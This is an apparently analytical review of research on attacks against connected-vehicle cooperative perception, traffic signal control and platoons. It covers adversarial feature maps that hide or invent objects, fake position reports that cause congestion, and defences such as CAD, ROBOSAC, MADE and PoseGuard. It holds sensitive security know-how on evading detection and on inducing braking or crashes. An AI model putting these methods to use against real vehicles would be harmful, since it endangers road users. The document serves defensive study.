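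Intermediate fusion is the hardest case for the attacker to work out, because the false feature map has to affect the final output after passing through the rest of the neural network, while maps from honest vehicles counteract it. It also gives the attacker the most freedom, since individual numbers in a feature map do not have to obey the geometry of light as laser points do. An attacker with a copy of the model can calculate which changes would most reduce the model's confidence that an object is present, and apply them only around the target.

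Zhang and colleagues measured how often each attack succeeded. The last row is an older attack that they reproduced for comparison.

| Shared data | Adding an object | Removing an object |
|---|---|---|
| Late fusion (boxes) | 98.7% | 0.3% |
| Early fusion (laser points) | 86.0% | 87.3% |
| Intermediate fusion (feature maps) | 90.0% | 99.3% |
| Intermediate fusion, 2021 attack | 21.7% | 14.0% |

The 0.3% figure matters for near-future systems because the American and European standards for sharing sensor data cover detected objects. An insider in such a system could easily invent a pedestrian but could rarely hide one that an honest car had reported. Most of the alarming results on hidden objects concern feature maps, which cars on the road do not yet exchange.

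### Attacks on a chosen object in real time

In 2021, Tu and colleagues published the first attack on shared feature maps, which aimed to cause as many detection errors as possible anywhere in the scene. In Zhang and colleagues' reproduction, the attack produced an average of 56.2 false objects and 3.6 missed objects per frame, and some of the false objects were off the road or facing the wrong way. A human or a simple check would notice these errors at once. Tu and colleagues also assumed that the attacker already had every car's data for the frame under attack, which is impossible in practice.

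A LiDAR sensor typically completes a sweep every 100 milliseconds, and cars share their data after each one. This timing is an obstacle for an attacker, who has to send false data for sweep 20, for example, before seeing the other cars' data for that sweep. Zhang and colleagues solved this by having their attacker use sweep 19 to calculate the false data, predict where the target will be in sweep 20, and move the false data there. A target travelling at 15 metres per second moves 1.5 metres between sweeps.

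This gives the attacker a full cycle minus the time messages take to travel. Zhang and colleagues put the limit at 100 − 2t milliseconds, where t is the time one transmission takes. Their attack on feature maps took 89 milliseconds on average on a computer of the kind used in test vehicles, so it just fits if a transmission takes about five milliseconds. Later attacks fit easily. HetPoison, by Wang, Liu and colleagues, does its heavy calculation in advance and needs about two milliseconds per frame on a small onboard computer.

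Zhang and colleagues' new attacks on early and intermediate fusion succeeded at least 86% of the time. Each simulated scenario had three to five cooperating cars, one of them the attacker's, and a target within 30 metres of the receiving car. In their introduction, Zhang and colleagues report evaluating the attacks on 211 traffic scenarios, but in describing the simulated data they list 300 for adding objects and 300 for removing them.

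An attempt to add an object counted as a success if the false box overlapped the intended position at all. Under intermediate fusion, the average overlap was 0.46, where 1 is a perfect match. This generous test is a poor measure of precision, but it does not undermine the result, because a false car a metre or two out of place may still make a real one brake. The test for removing an object was stricter, since no detected box could touch the target.

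Several conditions affected the attacks less than one might expect:

- Position and timing errors of the size common in real systems made little difference.
- With one in ten messages lost, success rates fell by 10 to 20 percentage points but stayed above 60%. Half or more of the smallest drop came simply from the attacker's own messages going missing, so interference on the channel hinders insiders too.
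- Distance mattered under early fusion, where an attacker far from the target has few laser points to move. Under intermediate fusion, removal succeeded at least 97.7% of the time at every distance and level of visibility.
- Pedestrians were easier to remove than cars, because they reflect few laser points and the detector is less sure of them to begin with.

One model, FPV-RCNN, resisted removal attacks. It combines feature maps but also merges the cars' proposed boxes at a later stage, which gives it some of late fusion's protection.

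The researchers then drove three Lincoln cars with LiDAR and V2X radios at Mcity, the University of Michigan's test town, and recorded eight scenarios. In one, the receiving car was turning right while the attacker's car stood more than 30 metres away. Over five seconds, the attacker inserted a moving ghost car into 76% of frames under early fusion and an obstacle directly ahead into 92% under intermediate fusion. In another, the receiving car was leaving a parking space while a vehicle approached from behind. The early-fusion attack hid that vehicle for 45 frames but failed in the last five. The intermediate-fusion attack hid it in 96% of frames.

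The sensor noise and radio conditions in these tests were real. The attacks ran on the recordings afterwards, with the self-driving software Baidu Apollo as the receiving car, so no moving car received false data over the air.

### Why one sender can outweigh the others

Wang, Muller and colleagues showed that a common way of combining feature maps removes the protection that additional honest cars should provide against one that sends false data. Their attack, SOMBRA, exploits this weakness.

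The receiver combines the maps using attention. For each spot on the map, it compares its own features with those from every sender, scores each sender, and converts the scores into weights that add up to 1. The combined map is the weighted average of all the maps, so a car with a clear view of a spot can count for more than one behind a lorry. But the calculation gives more weight to data that looks informative without testing whether it agrees with anyone else's.

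SOMBRA changes the attacker's feature map in two ways at once. It lowers the model's confidence that the target exists, and it raises the attacker's score. Since the shares add up to 1, every gain for the attacker is a loss for the others, including the receiving car's own sensors. Wang and colleagues give a limit for the attacker's share:

share ≤ e^Δ / (e^Δ + N − 1)

N is the number of cars, including the receiver, and Δ is the amount by which the attacker has raised its score. With five cars and no manipulation, the attacker's share is 20%. Raising Δ to 3 increases it to 83%. With 50 cars, the same Δ gives only 29%, but raising it to 6 gives 89%. Δ is an exponent in the formula, while the honest cars only add to a sum, so a modest increase in Δ can offset a large increase in the number of cars.

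The formula is closer to an estimate than a limit, because it assumes that all cars had equal scores before the attack. Where honest cars see poorly, their scores may be lower, and the attacker's share can then exceed the formula's result.

Wang and colleagues tested SOMBRA on the simulated OPV2V scenarios and compared it with the method used in earlier attacks. The table covers targets in view of the receiving car's own sensors. An attack counted as a success only if the chosen object vanished and no more than two false ones appeared in the frame.

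| Perception model | Chosen object, earlier method | Chosen object, SOMBRA | Every object in view, SOMBRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttFusion | 15.3% | 99.6% | 99.95% |
| CoAlign | 1.1% | 99.1% | 99.8% |
| Where2comm | 2.6% | 78.2% | 55.2% |
| V2VAM | 99.8% | 97.4% | 100% |

The 99% success rate that Wang and colleagues report is accurate for AttFusion and CoAlign and nearly accurate for V2VAM, but not for Where2comm. The attack was also easy to notice on Where2comm, where overall accuracy fell from 0.91 to 0.20, while AttFusion's accuracy hardly changed. V2VAM was already highly vulnerable to the earlier method. It adds the strongest signal from any car to its combined map, which helps it keep good data in heavy traffic but also helps an attacker who sends a strong false signal.

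The low figures for the earlier method are consistent with the 99.3% that Zhang and colleagues measured, because Wang and colleagues let the attacker receive data only from the victim, used fewer and smaller steps, and counted a frame with many false objects as a failure.

The claim of "less than 1% perturbation strength" means that SOMBRA needed about a hundredth of the change that earlier attacks needed for similar results, not that the attacker altered its feature map by less than 1%.

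SOMBRA also needs less information than earlier attacks, which relied on knowing what data the receiving car was combining. An attacker driving 400 metres behind the receiver may be out of radio range of an honest car 500 metres in front of it, and would then not know all the data the receiver is combining. SOMBRA uses only the receiver's own last feature map, which the receiver broadcasts, and makes up for the missing data by taking a larger share of the attention. A car that received data without sharing any would deny the attacker this input, but it would contribute nothing to other cars.

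To test whether more cooperating cars would help, Wang and colleagues simulated a traffic jam with 50 of them. On AttFusion, SOMBRA removed 99.3% of objects, compared with 56.9% for the earlier method. Part of that comes from the number of cars, since AttFusion missed 39.9% of objects even without an attack. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that current radio links could not carry 50 cars' feature maps, so the experiment tests the mathematics more than it tests likely road conditions.

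The two attackers differ most clearly in their effect on objects in plain view. A jammer cannot hide the cyclist at the junction from a car whose own LiDAR detects the cyclist, but an insider can. HetPoison confirmed this with a different method. On the two systems where it worked best, it removed 39% and 51% of the objects that only the receiving car had detected. The receiving car would have done better to ignore its partners, but it cannot know that while it trusts them.

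### What the attacker has to know

Nearly all these results assume white-box access to the perception model, which is natural if every participant has it installed. Wang, Muller and colleagues add that carmakers may share models so that their cars can cooperate, that attackers can extract a model from a car or a software update, and that a supplier may leak it. They concede the assumption is strong. A carmaker could keep the model in a protected part of the processor, called a trusted execution environment, though such hardware also has weaknesses.

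An attacker can add an object under late or early fusion without any access to the model, and can remove one under early fusion with only the ability to run the model. For feature maps, the access needed depends on whether false data designed against one model also works on another.

When Wang and colleagues designed SOMBRA's changes on AttFusion, CoAlign or V2VAM and applied them to the other models, the receiver lost every object more than 99% of the time. Changes designed on Where2comm made the receiver lose every object only about half the time, though they still removed around 94% of objects. But all four models came from one public collection and are probably more alike than rival carmakers' systems would be.

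In *Zero-Query Transferable Pretend Benign Attacks with Amortized Online Generation for Cooperative Perception*, Lin, Huang and colleagues (2026) study their own attack, Pretend Benign, which keeps the attacker's data consistent with everything the receiver can see and places the errors where the receiver has little data. Shared data is most valuable where a car cannot see, which is also where the car is least able to check it. Lin and colleagues call this a verification asymmetry, and the attack exploits it. The original version worked badly on models whose first layers, which turn sensor data into features, differed from those of the model it was designed on.

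Their new version prepares the attack on several models, so it depends less on the details of any one. It needs neither the victim's model nor any feedback from it, and it generates each false message in under 56 milliseconds. White-box access therefore seems to be convenient for the attacker but not necessary, at least in simulation and where the cars exchange feature maps in compatible formats. The approach has a drawback, because places that a car cannot see are usually far from it. In a typical Pretend Benign scenario in *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving*, the nearest false object was more than 20 metres from the victim.

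### Cars that run different models

Zhang and colleagues' attacks and SOMBRA also assume that all cars run the same model. Recent work such as *All Vehicles Can Lie* (2026) still makes this assumption, giving every vehicle the same encoder, fusion module and detector. Real carmakers use different sensors and software, so a car could make little use of another manufacturer's feature maps without translating them.

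Wang, Liu and colleagues tested HetPoison on five systems that perform such translation. The scores are average precision before and after the attack. In these tests, the attacker had prepared the attack on a system of the same type as the victim's.

| System | How it reconciles different cars | Simulated traffic | Real recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| HEAL | Each sender learns to produce a common format | 0.866 → 0.200 | 0.744 → 0.290 |
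| STAMP | Adapters convert to and from a common format | 0.899 → 0.063 | 0.720 → 0.340 |
| UniTrans | One general translator handles every pair | 0.882 → 0.128 | 0.746 → 0.089 |
| GenComm | The receiver rebuilds the map from a short summary | 0.880 → 0.768 | 0.771 → 0.153 |
| CodeFilling | Senders choose entries from a fixed table | 0.876 → 0.709 | 0.746 → 0.709 |

Variety among cars did not protect HEAL, STAMP or UniTrans. An attack prepared on HEAL worked almost as well on STAMP, and vice versa, so the attacker did not need to know which of the two the victim used. Such an attack was much weaker against UniTrans and had almost no effect on CodeFilling, whose score stayed at about 0.85.

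CodeFilling resists attack because its message format is narrow. A sender transmits only the index numbers of entries in a shared table, so an attacker can pick wrong entries but cannot invent values outside the table. Even an idealised attacker who could change entries freely would have reduced the simulated score only to 0.686. This is the clearest sign in these studies that the design of a message format can limit what an insider can do, as a list of boxes does under late fusion. GenComm's resistance in simulation is less reassuring because it disappeared on real recordings, and a slower search that analysed the victim's model frame by frame lowered the simulated score to 0.369.

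HetPoison also allowed the attacker large changes, up to roughly the size of the receiver's own feature values, so SOMBRA's results with tiny changes may not carry over to these systems. Random noise of the same size lowered HEAL's simulated score only to 0.744, so the damage comes from the design of the changes.

### Simulated traffic and real recordings

Most of these figures come from simulated traffic, because Zhang and colleagues' scenarios and SOMBRA's tests both use OPV2V. Wang, Muller and colleagues ran SOMBRA on a computer in a real test vehicle, but fed it simulated data. They say the real datasets available to them either were restricted or involved only two cooperating cars.

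HetPoison provides the best check so far because it tested the same attack on simulated and real data. In simulation, the attack removed 76% of detected objects on HEAL and 91% on STAMP. On real recordings from two vehicles and two roadside units, it removed between 52% and 61% of detected vehicles on the same two systems. Objects that only the other participants could see were easier to hide, and every attack in the comparison erased at least 80% of them.

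All of these figures describe receivers without a defence such as CAD or LUCIA.

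## Whether false messages change how vehicles drive

Success rates for attacks on cooperative perception measure how often real objects vanish from a car's list of detected objects or false ones appear on it. These errors do harm only if they change how a vehicle brakes or steers, or when a traffic light turns green.

The 2018 risk assessment found no direct risk to life partly because it covered only systems that warn a driver, who then decides whether to brake. Several newer systems respond to messages without waiting for a driver to decide. Some traffic signals set their green times from the positions that cars broadcast. Vehicles in a platoon, a group that travels close together, adjust their speed in response to radio messages.

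Automated cars can also use shared detections to plan their path. In a simulation by Redmill and Srinivasan, a car turning right at a junction steered around a stopped vehicle hidden from its own sensors. An invented vehicle could cause the same manoeuvre, so they also simulated a false obstacle, and their defence identified its sender.

### Traffic signals that plan around reported positions

In *Exposing Congestion Attack on Emerging Connected Vehicle based Traffic Signal Control*, Chen, Yin and colleagues (2018) examined I-SIG, a signal controller developed with USDOT sponsorship that uses status messages to plan green times. I-SIG reduced total delay by 26.6% in tests at real junctions in Arizona and California. Total delay is the extra time all cars spend compared with driving through at the speed limit.

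The attacker in the study is an insider with one car who falsifies only its position and speed. The car can be parked at a petrol station beside the junction. The attacker receives the same broadcasts as the junction and can run the same software on a laptop, since I-SIG's code is public.

I-SIG plans in stages, with one stage serving the traffic on one road, including left turns, and the next serving the crossing road. The software calculates each approaching car's arrival time by dividing its reported distance by its reported speed. It then searches for the plan that leaves the fewest cars unserved, breaking ties by least delay.

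By default, the signal-control software plans only two stages ahead, so each direction gets one green light per plan. Suppose the attacker reports a nonexistent car 150 metres away, moving at 3 metres per second, which would arrive in 50 seconds. A good plan would make one slow car wait for the next green, but a two-stage plan doesn't include a next green, so the software extends the current one and keeps the crossing traffic waiting.

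Chen and colleagues tried every possible false report on 873 snapshots of simulated traffic. The most harmful report for each snapshot increased total delay by 68.1% on average. I-SIG normally cuts delay to 0.734 of its level without the system, so the attack raises delay to 0.734 × 1.681 = 1.234 of that level, an increase of 23.4%.

The developers told the researchers that they chose two stages because a plan has to be ready within about five to seven seconds, and planning three stages already took the roadside unit more than three seconds. Planning five stages ahead would reduce the harm in the snapshots to 11.5%, but only if at least 95% of cars have radios.

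Below that share, I-SIG estimates where the cars without radios are. It takes the farthest stopped car with a radio as the end of the queue and assumes one car for every 6.56 metres up to that point. An attacker who falsely reports being stopped 200 metres back in an empty lane adds about 30 imaginary cars to the estimate.

To test the attacks under realistic conditions, the researchers filmed an hour of traffic at a real junction, reproduced it in a simulator and attacked every time I-SIG generated a signal plan. The table gives the increase in total delay.

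| Cars with radios | Two-stage planning (default) | Five-stage planning |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 66.7% | 4.8% |
| 75% | 61.7% | 181.6% |
| 50% | 64.2% | 193.3% |
| 25% | 46.2% | 133.2% |

Five-stage planning nearly defeats the attack when every car has a radio, but makes the attack far worse when some cars do not. With more stages, the software can keep postponing real cars in favour of the imaginary queue. Left-turning cars then overflowed their lane and blocked traffic going straight. In one simulated run, this began after about 19 minutes. From then on, about 22% of cars arriving from one direction took more than seven minutes to make a trip that normally takes half a minute. Faster roadside computers alone would therefore help only once nearly all cars have radios, which USDOT expected to take 25 to 30 years from the start of a mandate.

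Huang, Wong and colleagues (2020) explain in *Impact Evaluation of Falsified Data Attacks on Connected Vehicle Based Traffic* that separate monitoring hardware in the signal cabinet prevents the attack from turning crossing directions green at the same time or changing the minimum and maximum green times. The attack causes delay, which is serious for a city but a different kind of harm from a crash.

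Huang and colleagues also tested an attacker who does not know how the controller works. This attacker records the cars' messages and the signals' responses, then trains a simple decision-tree model to imitate the controller. One false vehicle per attack increased delay by 19%, and up to ten increased it by 23%. These figures are much lower than the 66.7% in Chen and colleagues' test, although the junctions and traffic also differed. The lower figures are probably the better guide to attacks on a commercial controller whose software is secret. The stronger attack is possible on I-SIG because its code is public.

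A junction can compare the messages with its own sensors, but traffic cameras see about 100 metres and the radio reaches about 300, so an attacker can place the false car out of view. Shen, Wan and colleagues, in *Detecting Data Spoofing in Connected Vehicle based Intelligent Traffic Signal Control*, extend the check with a standard model of how drivers follow each other:

x_follow(t + τ) = x_lead(t) − d

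The following car repeats the leading car's path after a reaction time of 1.0 to 1.7 seconds, at a distance of roughly 6 to 10 metres. Starting from the cars on camera, the detector estimates where each car farther back should be and gives a worse score to those whose messages disagree with the estimate. It then reruns the signal plan without the most suspicious cars to see whether they were causing the delay.

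In simulation, the detector caught at least 95% of the two congestion attacks, with false alarms in at most 7% of cases. Waiting a few seconds for more cars to come into view improves the estimate, and this delay is acceptable because the worst congestion takes many minutes to develop.

### False data inside a platoon

Cars in a platoon use cooperative adaptive cruise control to follow each other. *Analyzing Attacks on Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control (CACC)* simulates a platoon of eight cars in which an insider controls car 3 rather than the lead car, because whoever drives the lead car already controls the platoon.

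The attacker falsifies one value at a time. Its reported position drifts away from the true one by 3 to 11 metres every second, or it reports a fixed false speed or acceleration. The researchers tried this on three controllers, the formulas that turn measurements and messages into acceleration:

- The constant-spacing controller combines the measured gap with the speed and acceleration broadcast by the leader and the car ahead.
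- The Ploeg controller estimates the acceleration of the car ahead if its messages stop, and keeps larger gaps at higher speeds.
- The consensus controller uses the position, speed and acceleration of every car in the platoon.

| Controller | False position | False speed | False acceleration | All messages jammed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant spacing | No crash | Crashes | Crashes | Crashes |
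| Ploeg | No crash | No crash | Crashes | Some crashes |
| Consensus | Crashes | No crash | No crash | Some crashes |

False values caused crashes only in controllers that used them, but the consensus controller withstood false speeds and accelerations, probably because it draws on data from every car in the platoon. If a false message makes a car five metres behind another accelerate at 2 metres per second squared while the car ahead keeps a steady speed, the cars collide after 2.2 seconds unless the radar reading overrides the message. The speed difference at impact is 4.5 metres per second, or 16 km/h. In the simulated crashes caused by false positions, it was 2 to 9 metres per second.

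The last column weakens the case for treating insiders as a separate danger here. An outsider without credentials can jam a platoon, and with the constant-spacing controller, the attacker could cause a crash by starting to jam at any time within a window of at least two seconds. The simulation dropped every message, which is the worst case for jamming, but it still suggests that close following by radio is dangerous if messages are false or don't arrive.

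The false values were crude, including accelerations of 30 metres per second squared, about three times that of a falling object. The researchers expect plausibility checks to catch most of these attacks. They suggest that falsifying several values consistently would be harder to detect, but they did not test this. They recommend that when messages fail or conflict, all cars in a platoon switch together to relying on their own sensors.

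Later work builds the protection into the controller. In *Distributed Attack-Resilient Platooning Against False Data Injection* (2024), the second car received a false message that the leader was accelerating as hard as possible. It sped up and moved closer to the leader, but a limit on how close the cars could get prevented a collision even with the attack detector switched off. With the detector on, the platoon moved the compromised car to the back, where no other car relied on its messages. A malicious driver might refuse to move there, so the distance limit is the more dependable protection.

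### How half a metre becomes an emergency stop

Before an automated car brakes, a tracker links the combined detections from successive frames into a path for each object, a predictor extends the path into the future, and a planner chooses the car's speed and direction. Most attack studies stop at the first step. *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving*, published in May 2026, follows the false data through all three.

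The PosePert attack shifts the reported position of a real object by at most half a metre per frame and leaves every object on the list. A "move-in" attack shifts the reported position of a car in the next lane towards the victim's lane, to make the victim brake. A "move-out" attack shifts an obstacle's reported position out of the victim's path, so that the victim brakes too late.

Making a neighbouring car appear half a metre closer for a single frame has no effect, because the tracker smooths out the small variations that are normal in detections. The car's estimated sideways speed stays close to zero.

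Suppose three successive frames, a tenth of a second apart, show the car 0.17, 0.33 and 0.5 metres closer, so that it appears to be moving sideways at about 1.7 metres per second. If the predictor extends that movement over the next two seconds, it places the car another 3.3 metres over, nearly the width of a lane, and the planner brakes for a lane change that isn't happening. In the study's tests, the tracker's error reached about 1.4 metres, and the predictor enlarged it to between three and five metres.

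PosePert produces each false position in the victim's combined perception in three steps:

1. It simulates the laser reflections that the neighbouring car would produce at the false position and converts them into a feature map.
2. It multiplies the values by a factor between 1.2 and 3, depending on the perception model, so that they outweigh the honest data. Larger factors distort the detected box.
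3. A small neural network corrects the result for the surrounding scene.

The calculation takes 36 milliseconds on a server, well within the time of one LiDAR sweep. The attacker knows the perception model but not the victim's tracker or predictor, so it plans with its own prediction model and revises the plan at every frame.

The researchers first applied the attack to recorded scenes and counted how often the predictor placed the neighbouring car within three metres of the victim, close enough for self-driving software to brake hard. The ranges below cover three assumptions about the attacker's knowledge of the victim's predictor. CAD is the defence by Zhang and colleagues, and PoseGuard is the new study's own.

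| Perception model and data | Dangerous predictions | Detected by CAD | Detected by PoseGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttFusion, simulated traffic | 19–50% | 11–13% | 80–84% |
| V2VNet, simulated traffic | 28–46% | 6–8% | 58–59% |
| CoBEVT, simulated traffic | 24–46% | 5–6% | 76–77% |
| AttFusion, real recordings | 7–11% | about 6% | 49–53% |

The figure of "up to 50%" comes from the simulated case most favourable to the attack. On real recordings the attack was several times less effective, with at most five dangerous predictions in 45 scenes. This is probably partly because the predicted gap without an attack averaged about 7 metres in the recordings, compared with 4.6 in simulation. In every test, the attack reduced the average gap by less than a metre. It matters mainly in the minority of situations where another car is already close.

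Recorded traffic cannot react to a braking car, so the researchers also ran a closed-loop simulation with two cooperating vehicles, the victim and the attacker. In it, the victim perceives, plans and drives at every step. In the move-in attack, the victim braked without cause in 9 of 12 runs (75%). It lost 11.7 km/h on average, about half its speed, within a second. In the worst case, it slowed from at least 22 km/h to 6.5 km/h on a clear road.

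The move-out attack hid the danger of a stopped vehicle that slightly blocked the lane. In 4 of 10 runs, the victim braked with less than 1.5 seconds left before impact instead of 2.6, and some runs ended in collisions at 12 to 14 km/h.

These runs are good evidence that small errors can pass through the whole chain and change how a car drives, but weak evidence of how often this would happen. With only twelve runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about half to nine in ten, and the researchers note that the attack did not always cause braking when they repeated a run on a road where it had worked. No honest third car contradicted the attacker, and the speeds were low. A stop from motorway speed with traffic close behind would be more dangerous, but the study did not simulate one.

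### Why existing defences miss the shift

None of the existing defences detected more than about 13% of these attacks at thresholds that wrongly flagged 5% of clean cases. Flagging 5% of cases at random would have caught 5% of the attacks, and several defences did hardly better.

CAD compares the areas that different cars mark as occupied. If a car two metres wide appears half a metre to one side, its false position still covers three quarters of its true one, and the remaining strip is too narrow for CAD to detect reliably. CAD did much better on single frames with shifts of half a metre to two metres, detecting 47% to 73% of attacks in simulated traffic.

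LUCIA compares entire feature maps, and the attack changes less than 0.04% of one. The attacker's trust score fell only from 0.509 to 0.494.

PoseGuard checks only objects whose predicted path comes close to the car's own. It ignores those on which the combined detection agrees with the car's own sensors. For the rest, it compares the small part of each sender's feature map that covers the object, where the attacker's amplified values stand out. PoseGuard detected 58% to 84% of the attacks on simulated traffic and about half on real recordings. It also raised an alarm in all 22 closed-loop runs.

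An attacker could make PosePert harder to detect by leaving out its amplification. In the single-frame tests, the version without amplification still moved the detected box to roughly the intended place in 42% to 68% of simulated cases, while PoseGuard detected it in only 9% to 15%. The researchers describe this as trading reliability for stealth. The loss of reliability seems small on V2VNet and CoBEVT, although the paper reports no driving results for this weaker version. PoseGuard also only raises an alarm, and its designers don't specify how the car should respond.

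### Three reasons for doubt

Sceptics can argue that a well-designed car would not let a message override its own sensors. *Waving the Double-Edged Sword*, by Liu, Luo and colleagues, proposes that every vehicle remain responsible for avoiding collisions even when the network is unavailable. This argument is strong against PosePert, which shifts objects close to the victim that its own LiDAR can usually detect. A car that trusted its own detections of nearby vehicles over messages would have little reason to brake. The PosePert paper accepts this as an alternative defence but says that no one has a reliable way to decide when a car's own view is good enough.

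The argument that a car can check messages against its own sensors is much weaker where the car has no view. Liu, Luo and colleagues give the example of a false report that a pedestrian is about to run out from behind a bus. A car that ignores such reports avoids pointless emergency stops but also misses the warning when a pedestrian is really there. Slowing down moderately would limit the harm in both cases, though the car would sometimes slow for no reason.

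Platoon vehicles that trust their own sensors over messages have to drive farther apart. A study cited in the 2017 platoon paper found that ordinary adaptive cruise control needed a gap of 2.2 seconds to keep a line of cars stable. At 100 km/h that is 61 metres, compared with 5 to 20 metres in the simulated constant-spacing platoons. The cars would be safer, but the platoon would lose most of its benefit. I-SIG did not check messages against any other source, but Chen and colleagues suggest that its operators could reuse the vehicle detectors already buried at stop lines, and add cameras if those are not enough.

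Another reason for doubt is that cooperative perception is still experimental. PosePert therefore has few if any targets on today's roads, and the researchers tested academic models with separate tracking and prediction programs, which carmakers may not use. The danger from shared detections may therefore be some way off. This doubt applies less to false status messages and warnings, because Volkswagen's Travel Assist can already slow a car for a queue its driver cannot see, and Chen and colleagues reported in 2018 that I-SIG was being deployed in Tampa.

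The third reason is that none of these studies reports an attack on a public road. Their evidence comes from simulations, recordings and controlled experiments. The lack of real cases is a reason to think an attack is unlikely at present. It is weaker evidence about the future, since few vehicles yet act on messages without a driver's judgement, and the European and American standards for reporting misbehaviour date only from 2023 and 2024. Attacks could also go unrecognised, because the owner of a car targeted with PosePert would notice only a sudden stop on an empty road and could easily blame a software fault.

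## Whether honest vehicles can tell who is lying

A receiving car may notice that shared data is wrong without being able to tell which sender is at fault. For example, the LiDAR on a car approaching a junction cannot detect a pedestrian behind a parked van. A car in the side street reports the pedestrian, while another car with a clear view reports an empty road. The approaching car can tell that one report is wrong, but both carry valid signatures and it has no observation of its own to check them against.

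Defences for cooperative perception differ mainly in what they use as a reference to settle conflicts between vehicles' data. The reference can be the receiver's own sensors, data from the other senders, a set of examples from honest vehicles, or what the receiver perceived a moment earlier. An attacker gets past a defence by corrupting its reference or by attacking where the reference gives no information.

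### Maps of free and occupied space

Zhang and colleagues designed Collaborative Anomaly Detection (CAD) to defend against their own attacks. Alongside its usual data, each vehicle broadcasts a flat map that labels the road as free, occupied or unknown. The vehicle removes the laser points that hit the ground, groups the rest into clusters and marks the clusters' outlines as occupied. It marks the road as free where the beams reached the ground unobstructed, and as unknown behind obstacles or beyond about 50 metres. Each map takes up around 10 kilobytes.

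The receiver looks for places that one vehicle marks as free and another as occupied. It trusts its own sensors where they cover these places and drops the rest from the combined map. It then compares the map with the list of objects it has detected. A detected car in an area the map marks as free is probably invented, and an occupied area with no detected object suggests that someone has hidden one.

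In the test-town recordings, an attacker inserted a ghost car where the receiver could not see. Another car's map showed the road there was free, and CAD raised an alarm when the ghost was 15 metres from the receiver. Across the recorded scenarios, the alarm came at least 1.5 seconds before a collision or hard braking. A car at 50 km/h covers 21 metres in that time and needs about 14 metres to stop, so the alarm would be just early enough if the car reacted at once.

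Zhang and colleagues report that CAD detected 91.5% of attacks with fewer than 3% false alarms. It detected only 81% to 84% of the attacks that matter most, in which the attacker chose which object to add or remove, and false alarms stayed below 3% for all but one type of these. It caught every case of the older untargeted attack, which fills the scene with dozens of false objects.

Wang and colleagues are much more critical of CAD, saying that it detects only around 40% of removal attacks and does about as well on them as random guessing. The 40% figure also counts objects the perception system missed on its own, many of them too far away for the maps to cover. For objects the attacker had removed, the rate was over 80%. Their stronger objection is that CAD reports a suspicious place but does not correct the list of objects. Zhang and colleagues also accept that CAD can identify the likely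 attacker only by majority vote, which works poorly if honest cars do not dominate the road.

CAD needs at least one honest vehicle that can see the disputed spot. In simulated scenes with three to five cooperating vehicles, honest maps covered 95.6% of the area within 30 metres of the victim. Coverage would be lower on a quiet road or where few cars share data. The maps also have to describe the same moment, because traffic moves between sweeps. In tests with added timing errors, CAD detected about 60% of invented objects when it aligned the maps and 35% when it didn't, with under 5% false alarms. False alarms rose to about 14% for pedestrians, who cover so little of the map that ordinary errors look like conflicts.

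### Groups of senders that agree

Li, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *Among Us*, check shared data against the receiver's own sensors. Their method, ROBOSAC, adapts a statistical technique for fitting a model to data that contains outliers. The receiver first detects objects using only its own LiDAR. It then picks a few senders at random, adds their data and detects again. Data from honest partners should add some objects and leave the others in place, while an attacker's data is expected to change the result drastically. If the two results are close enough, the receiver keeps the combined one. Otherwise it draws another group, and if it runs out of attempts it relies on its own sensors.

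Suppose five vehicles share data, one of them lies, and the receiver wants three partners. Four of the ten possible groups of three leave out the liar, so a random draw has a 60% chance of including it. The chance that ten draws all include the liar is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%, so the receiver has over a 99% chance of finding an honest group within ten draws. With two liars, only one of the ten groups is all honest. Each draw then fails 90% of the time, and the receiver needs 44 draws to reach 99%.

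Li and colleagues calculate 7 and 19 draws for these two cases, using this formula:

p = 1 − [1 − (1 − η)ˢ]ᴺ

Here η is the share of attackers, s the number of partners wanted, N the number of draws, and p the probability of finding at least one clean group. The formula treats each choice of partner as independent, which is a good approximation in a large crowd, where picking one honest vehicle hardly changes who is left. With one liar in five, the formula gives a 0.8³ = 51% chance of drawing a clean group, but the exact chance is 40%. The measurements fit the exact count better. With two liars, the receiver needed 10.36 draws on average, close to the expected ten, and found a clean group within 19 draws in 86% of frames, while the formula predicts 99%.

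Each draw took 27 milliseconds on a powerful graphics card. The test data had five LiDAR sweeps a second, which left time for about seven draws per sweep. At the more typical ten sweeps a second there would be time for three, enough to find a clean group 78% of the time with one liar and 27% with two. An insider who holds several valid certificates can make the search longer without a second car:

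| Vehicles sharing data | Clean groups of three | Draws for 99% | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four honest, one liar | 4 of 10 | 10 | 0.3 seconds |
| Three honest, two liars | 1 of 10 | 44 | 1.2 seconds |
| Four honest, one liar with four identities | 4 of 56 | 63 | 1.7 seconds |

Random sampling wastes attempts when there are few vehicles, because it can draw the same group more than once. A receiver that never repeated a group would find one without liars within seven attempts if one vehicle in five were lying, and within ten if two were. ROBOSAC also has to know or estimate the share of attackers, which it can estimate by first trusting everyone and then trying smaller groups. *CP-Guard* (2024) uses a sampling method that needs no such estimate.

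ROBOSAC worked well against the attacks that Li and colleagues chose, with one liar among five senders. Average precision was 0.397 without a defence, 0.635 with only the receiver's own sensors and 0.773 with ROBOSAC. It would have been 0.780 with three partners known to be honest.

ROBOSAC can work even when most senders are attackers. When four of the five senders were attackers, it took 4.73 draws on average to find the one honest partner. But it depends on the receiver's own sensors being right and on the attack being large enough to notice. Li and colleagues foresaw that attackers might keep their effect on the output subtle, and SOMBRA, the attack by Wang and colleagues, does so by hiding a single object. When the object was in the receiver's view, ROBOSAC kept it in the output in only 3% to 7% of cases on three perception models, but in 82% on the fourth, Where2comm, where the attack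 caused many other visible errors.

### Testing each sender for unusual data

Zhao, Xiang and colleagues (2023), in *MADE*, test each sender separately against the receiver, so the work grows only in proportion to the number of senders. The receiver detects objects once with its own data and once with that sender's feature map added. MADE then applies two tests:

- The match test pairs each object the receiver detected alone with one in the combined result. It penalises lost confidence and shifted positions but ignores additional objects, because an honest sender is supposed to add some.
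- The reconstruction test takes the difference between the two fused feature maps and passes it through an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses data and rebuilds it. The researchers trained this network on differences between honest vehicles, so it rebuilds unfamiliar ones badly.

MADE converts each score into a p-value by ranking it among scores from honest vehicles. If 27 of 2,800 honest examples scored at least as badly as the sender, the p-value is (1 + 27) / (1 + 2,800), or about 0.01. The receiver removes a sender if either of the sender's two p-values is at most 0.025 or both are at most 0.05.

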